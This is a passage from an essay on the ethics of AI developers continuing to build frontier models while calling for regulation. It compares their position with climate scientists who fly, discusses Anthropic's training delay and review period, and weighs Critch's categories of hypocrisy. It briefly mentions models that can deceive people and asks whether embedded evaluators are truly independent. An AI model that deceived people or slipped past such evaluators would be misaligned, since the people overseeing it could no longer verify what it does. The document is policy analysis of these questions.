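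Losing ground hurts the company but doesn't make its restraint futile, because a pause by a leading developer would probably still delay frontier progress by weeks or months. But a developer can argue that it would sacrifice far more than the world would gain. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, that delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. On those figures, Anthropic gives up 14 to 21 days for each day the world gains, which is the same kind of imbalance Johnson found on the pasture.

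But a day gained for everyone is worth a great deal. If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, delaying that disaster by two days gives eight billion people a total of about 4.4 million more years of life in expectation, even if the delay doesn't make the disaster less likely. Skipping a Sunday drive, by contrast, delays a climate threshold by a tiny fraction of a second, which Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong could reasonably dismiss.

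The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) rejects making restraint conditional on rivals. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, "and do so unconditionally". He compares developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. Amodei proposes slowing down, but Häggström thinks the only sensible response is to stop the car.

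Johnson would say that nobody has a duty to make a sacrifice that cannot achieve its purpose. That reply is weak here because a developer controls its own model, as the driver in the fog controls the car. A better reply is that developers' fates are linked, and one that slows down may let a more reckless one take the lead. Häggström's principle that people should delay the disaster does not settle this case, because they may disagree about which choice would delay it.

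This disagreement is now debated under the acronym SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander argued against the idea in a November essay, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, replied in its favour. Raising awareness matters because a company that stops and explains why is also making an argument to governments and rivals, and it has a much larger audience than a passenger who stays at home.

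### Taking part to have influence

Jonathan Foley flew to meet donors and Katharine Hayhoe flew to reach audiences, but flying is incidental to their work. They would lose nothing if planes ran on clean fuel, and Hayhoe now gives most of her talks remotely. An AI developer has no similar substitute for building frontier models, which is both the activity it wants the law to limit and the source of its money and standing. A closer climate comparison would be an oil company that drilled more wells to pay for a campaign to cap oil production.

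This makes the defence harder to use but does not refute it. In Amodei's Race to the Top, a careful company influences its rivals by competing with them. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), illustrates this by supposing that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. With those odds, stopping alone looks like a bad bet.

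Whether it is a bad bet depends on how much the company's presence affects the race. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good result is:

(1/3 × 80%) + (2/3 × 60%) = 66.7%

If Anthropic leaves, the chance is 60%, so staying helps by 6.7 percentage points as long as its presence doesn't make everyone less careful. If the extra competition lowers every company's chance of success by more than 6.7 points, Anthropic should leave. This calculation favours staying more than the earlier one did, because here only the first company to succeed matters. In the earlier one, a third careful company added to the risk.

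Another difficulty is that any company can do this sum about itself. If OpenAI also believes that it has an 80% chance and its rivals 60%, both companies will stay, and at least one of them will be wrong about the other. Kevin Anderson similarly complained that every group thinks its own flights deserve an exception.

Individual employees are in a different position. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, writing that of the two leading companies, "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed publicly that AI might kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon is much more like an airline passenger than Anthropic is, because the company can replace him. Hubinger's reason for staying is more like Foley's,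 and may be better, because Coxon's critics and admirers both want more alignment research.

#### Whether safety research needs frontier models

The strongest reason to take part in AI development is that researchers may need to study powerful AI to make it safe. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then could barely deceive people or act coherently as agents. He writes that studying their alignment was like learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Kim Cobb's trips to collect corals in the Pacific have a similar justification.

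However, Amodei goes on to describe current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, which weakens the case for building more. If researchers already have more material than they can use, the argument supports studying these models for longer before training the next ones. Similarly, Cobb would not need to fly again while she still had a laboratory full of corals to analyse.

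A developer can answer that findings about today's models may not hold for much stronger ones, so safety researchers have to keep working on the strongest models available. That is a reason for somebody to have access to those models, but not for every safety-minded company to train its own. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic, for example, study frontier models that their own organisation did not build. A company that stopped training frontier models would depend on its rivals for similar access, and they might refuse.

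Pachocki gives another reason to continue: the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend it against dangerous AI. But he also warns that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness", in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. The defensive argument is compatible with some kinds of restraint. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, the company's commitment bars it from using a new model to improve later ones but allows it to use the model to find and fix security flaws.

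### Asking for rules instead of sacrifice

A developer can ask for rules while building AI without contradicting itself, just as someone can fly while campaigning for a flight tax. Amodei wants rules that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it wants to combine joint action by developers with government intervention, and neither company is demanding that others stop while it continues.

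The difference is that a scientist has no commercial interest in a flight tax. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. A law can favour an established company by requiring safety work that the company already does but a smaller competitor cannot afford. The *Washington Examiner* opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* also accuses Amodei of using fears of disaster to crush the competition.

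Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, makes a related complaint from a very different political position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all of the September proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He agrees with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm, and he thinks it is a mistake to let the industry design its own rules.

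Some of the November proposals are hard to explain as capture. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, and would not let a company escape liability just by complying. A company seeking a convenient rule would normally want it to override stricter ones. Anthropic would also lose a lot if it had to wait three months to use each new model, because it gets so much help from its own models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the difference to help from AI.

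Karpf's charge that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is also overstated. Even in September, Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and the November outline gives the government power to stop a training run. But who writes the details is still a serious question, because a rule about models with "significantly greater" capabilities, for instance, will be strict or lenient depending on who defines the phrase.

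Companies that ask for rules also need to have supported them when they had the chance. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, argues that developers stalled regulation for years and so helped create the race they now cite as their reason for continuing, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company can oppose a particular bill and still want regulation, but it should then tell the public which bill it would accept. In its autumn policy paper, OpenAI promised proposals on pacing "soon", while Amodei had already published an outline that critics could examine.

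The defence is also weaker when the law is unlikely to come. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". If Congress passes nothing for years, a company waiting for a law will carry on as before throughout that time. The same is true of a scientist waiting for a flight tax, but the scientist's flights will do much less damage.

### Admitting the gap

Amodei is fairly open about Anthropic's position and writes that the company has "made many mistakes". On Beck's account, this candour counts against calling him a hypocrite.

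In *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch applies the idea of hypocrisy directly to AI companies. He imagines companies that build artificial general intelligence (AGI) while it is unregulated, and that differ in what they say and do about the lack of regulation. The last column of the table applies Beck's test to his examples.

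| Critch's category | What the company says about building AGI | What it does | Is there a pretence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hypocrisy | Nobody should be allowed to without regulation | Doesn't build it | No |
| Reformative | The same, but we are doing it and calling for regulation | Builds it and works for regulation | No |
| Erosive | The same, but it is allowed, so we will, and regulation is hopeless | Builds it and does nothing for regulation | No |
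| Dishonest, feigning abstinence | Nobody should be allowed to | Builds it secretly | Yes |
| Dishonest, feigning opposition | Governments should regulate it | Builds it openly and secretly undermines regulation | Yes |

Critch thinks the reformative company behaves much better than the erosive one, and may do more good than the company that abstains. The reformative company takes resources from the activity it wants to stop and uses them to stop it. The erosive company is honest too, but it weakens the norm that AGI needs regulation, because it announces that it will ignore the norm and that nobody can enforce it. Critch therefore wants critics to reward honesty that supports reform rather than attack every inconsistency equally.

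Beck would not call either company a hypocrite, because neither pretends to be abstaining. Critch partly agrees, suggesting that perhaps reformative hypocrisy should not be called hypocrisy at all. They differ mainly in that Beck asks whether a company gives a false impression of its own conduct, while Critch asks how that conduct affects the rule the company says it wants. Beck also objects to lowering one's standards, which gives him a separate reason to criticise the erosive company.

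Critch's test is more useful for AI developers because they can be completely candid and still do enormous damage, but it is harder to apply. A company that feigns opposition looks exactly like a reformative one until somebody discovers its lobbying, and Critch warns that bad forms of hypocrisy can pass for the good one for a long time. If Bores is right about Massachusetts, that is evidence that OpenAI belongs nearer the bottom of the table than its public statements suggest.

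Anthropic does not fit the reformative row exactly. Critch's imagined company says that nobody should build AGI until there is adequate regulation, while Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants only to slow down. His position is less inconsistent, because building AI does not violate a norm he accepts. The clearest gap between what he advocates and what Anthropic does is in the waiting period. He thinks the law should require at least 60 days and has committed Anthropic to 14, but he published both numbers in the same essay.

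Critch's justification also requires a company to divert enough to reform to make up for what it builds. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent an amount equal to about 0.02% of its third-quarter revenue on federal lobbying. This figure understates what it diverts, because it spends far more on safety research and has helped to fund election campaigns. But safety research that makes its own models more useful does not clearly count as working against the race.

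Candour also leaves a developer with much more to answer for than a traveller. A scientist who admits to taking a flight admits to about $185 of expected harm, and may have little else to answer for. When a senior researcher at an AI company says the technology has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone, listeners have a reason to trust the researcher, but they have a stronger reason to ask why the company is still developing it.

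### Doing something in the meantime

Climate advocates who can't give up flying often cut back or take the train when they can. Amodei similarly describes Anthropic's measures as "first steps" towards following the proposed law voluntarily. This defence carries over well in principle, because anyone who makes it accepts a duty to hold back, and only the amount is in question. Voluntary steps can also help to produce a law, since legislators can see that a practice works and companies that already follow it have less reason to oppose it. The defence holds for Anthropic only if its steps are large enough.

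Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude models between the start of recursive self-improvement and the point when nobody can stop it. If all progress halts during each generation's wait, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström says he would normally be delighted to have three extra months of life, but that it is fairer to compare the delay with everything else Amodei could do, including giving up the project.

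Lifland is more positive about the idea, although the estimated delay is shorter because research continues while a company waits. The figures are medians from a highly uncertain model, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
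|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

On these estimates, the two-week wait achieves several times as much as the six-week delay to pretraining, if Anthropic continues it while AI takes over AI research. It also lets Anthropic practise a technique that a future law might require. But Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. Lifland thinks the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it.

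METR's estimate gives another way to judge the six weeks. A company that has doubled its speed would have to stop research for 26 weeks of the year to return to its earlier average pace. Six weeks is less than a quarter of that, and not all research has stopped. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise to slow down and still move faster than it did when Amodei was less worried.

Restraint may also have been less of a sacrifice than it looked. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, and its shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading doesn't show why investors were buying, but nothing in it suggests that the announcement frightened them. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone going public. Postponing it might have tested his priorities better than a delay that investors seemed happy to accept.

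Small steps may earn more trust than they deserve, as new light bulbs did for the researcher in Attari's experiment. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, is not persuaded by Anthropic's appeals and thinks Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. He was responding to Anthropic's call for a global pause mechanism, which came before the November steps. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the training delay is real restraint, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and planned to use its chips for later stages anyway.

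Embedded evaluators could answer that question, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Karpf doubts that they will be independent. He argues that bank supervisors have authority because the government requires them, whereas Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can dismiss them. He adds that if evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. METR did publish its finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace, which was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown but not bad news for its investors.

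Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if its security and alignment are not good enough by January. The evaluators could judge whether it had met its own standard, provided the company states that standard in advance and lets them publish their conclusion.
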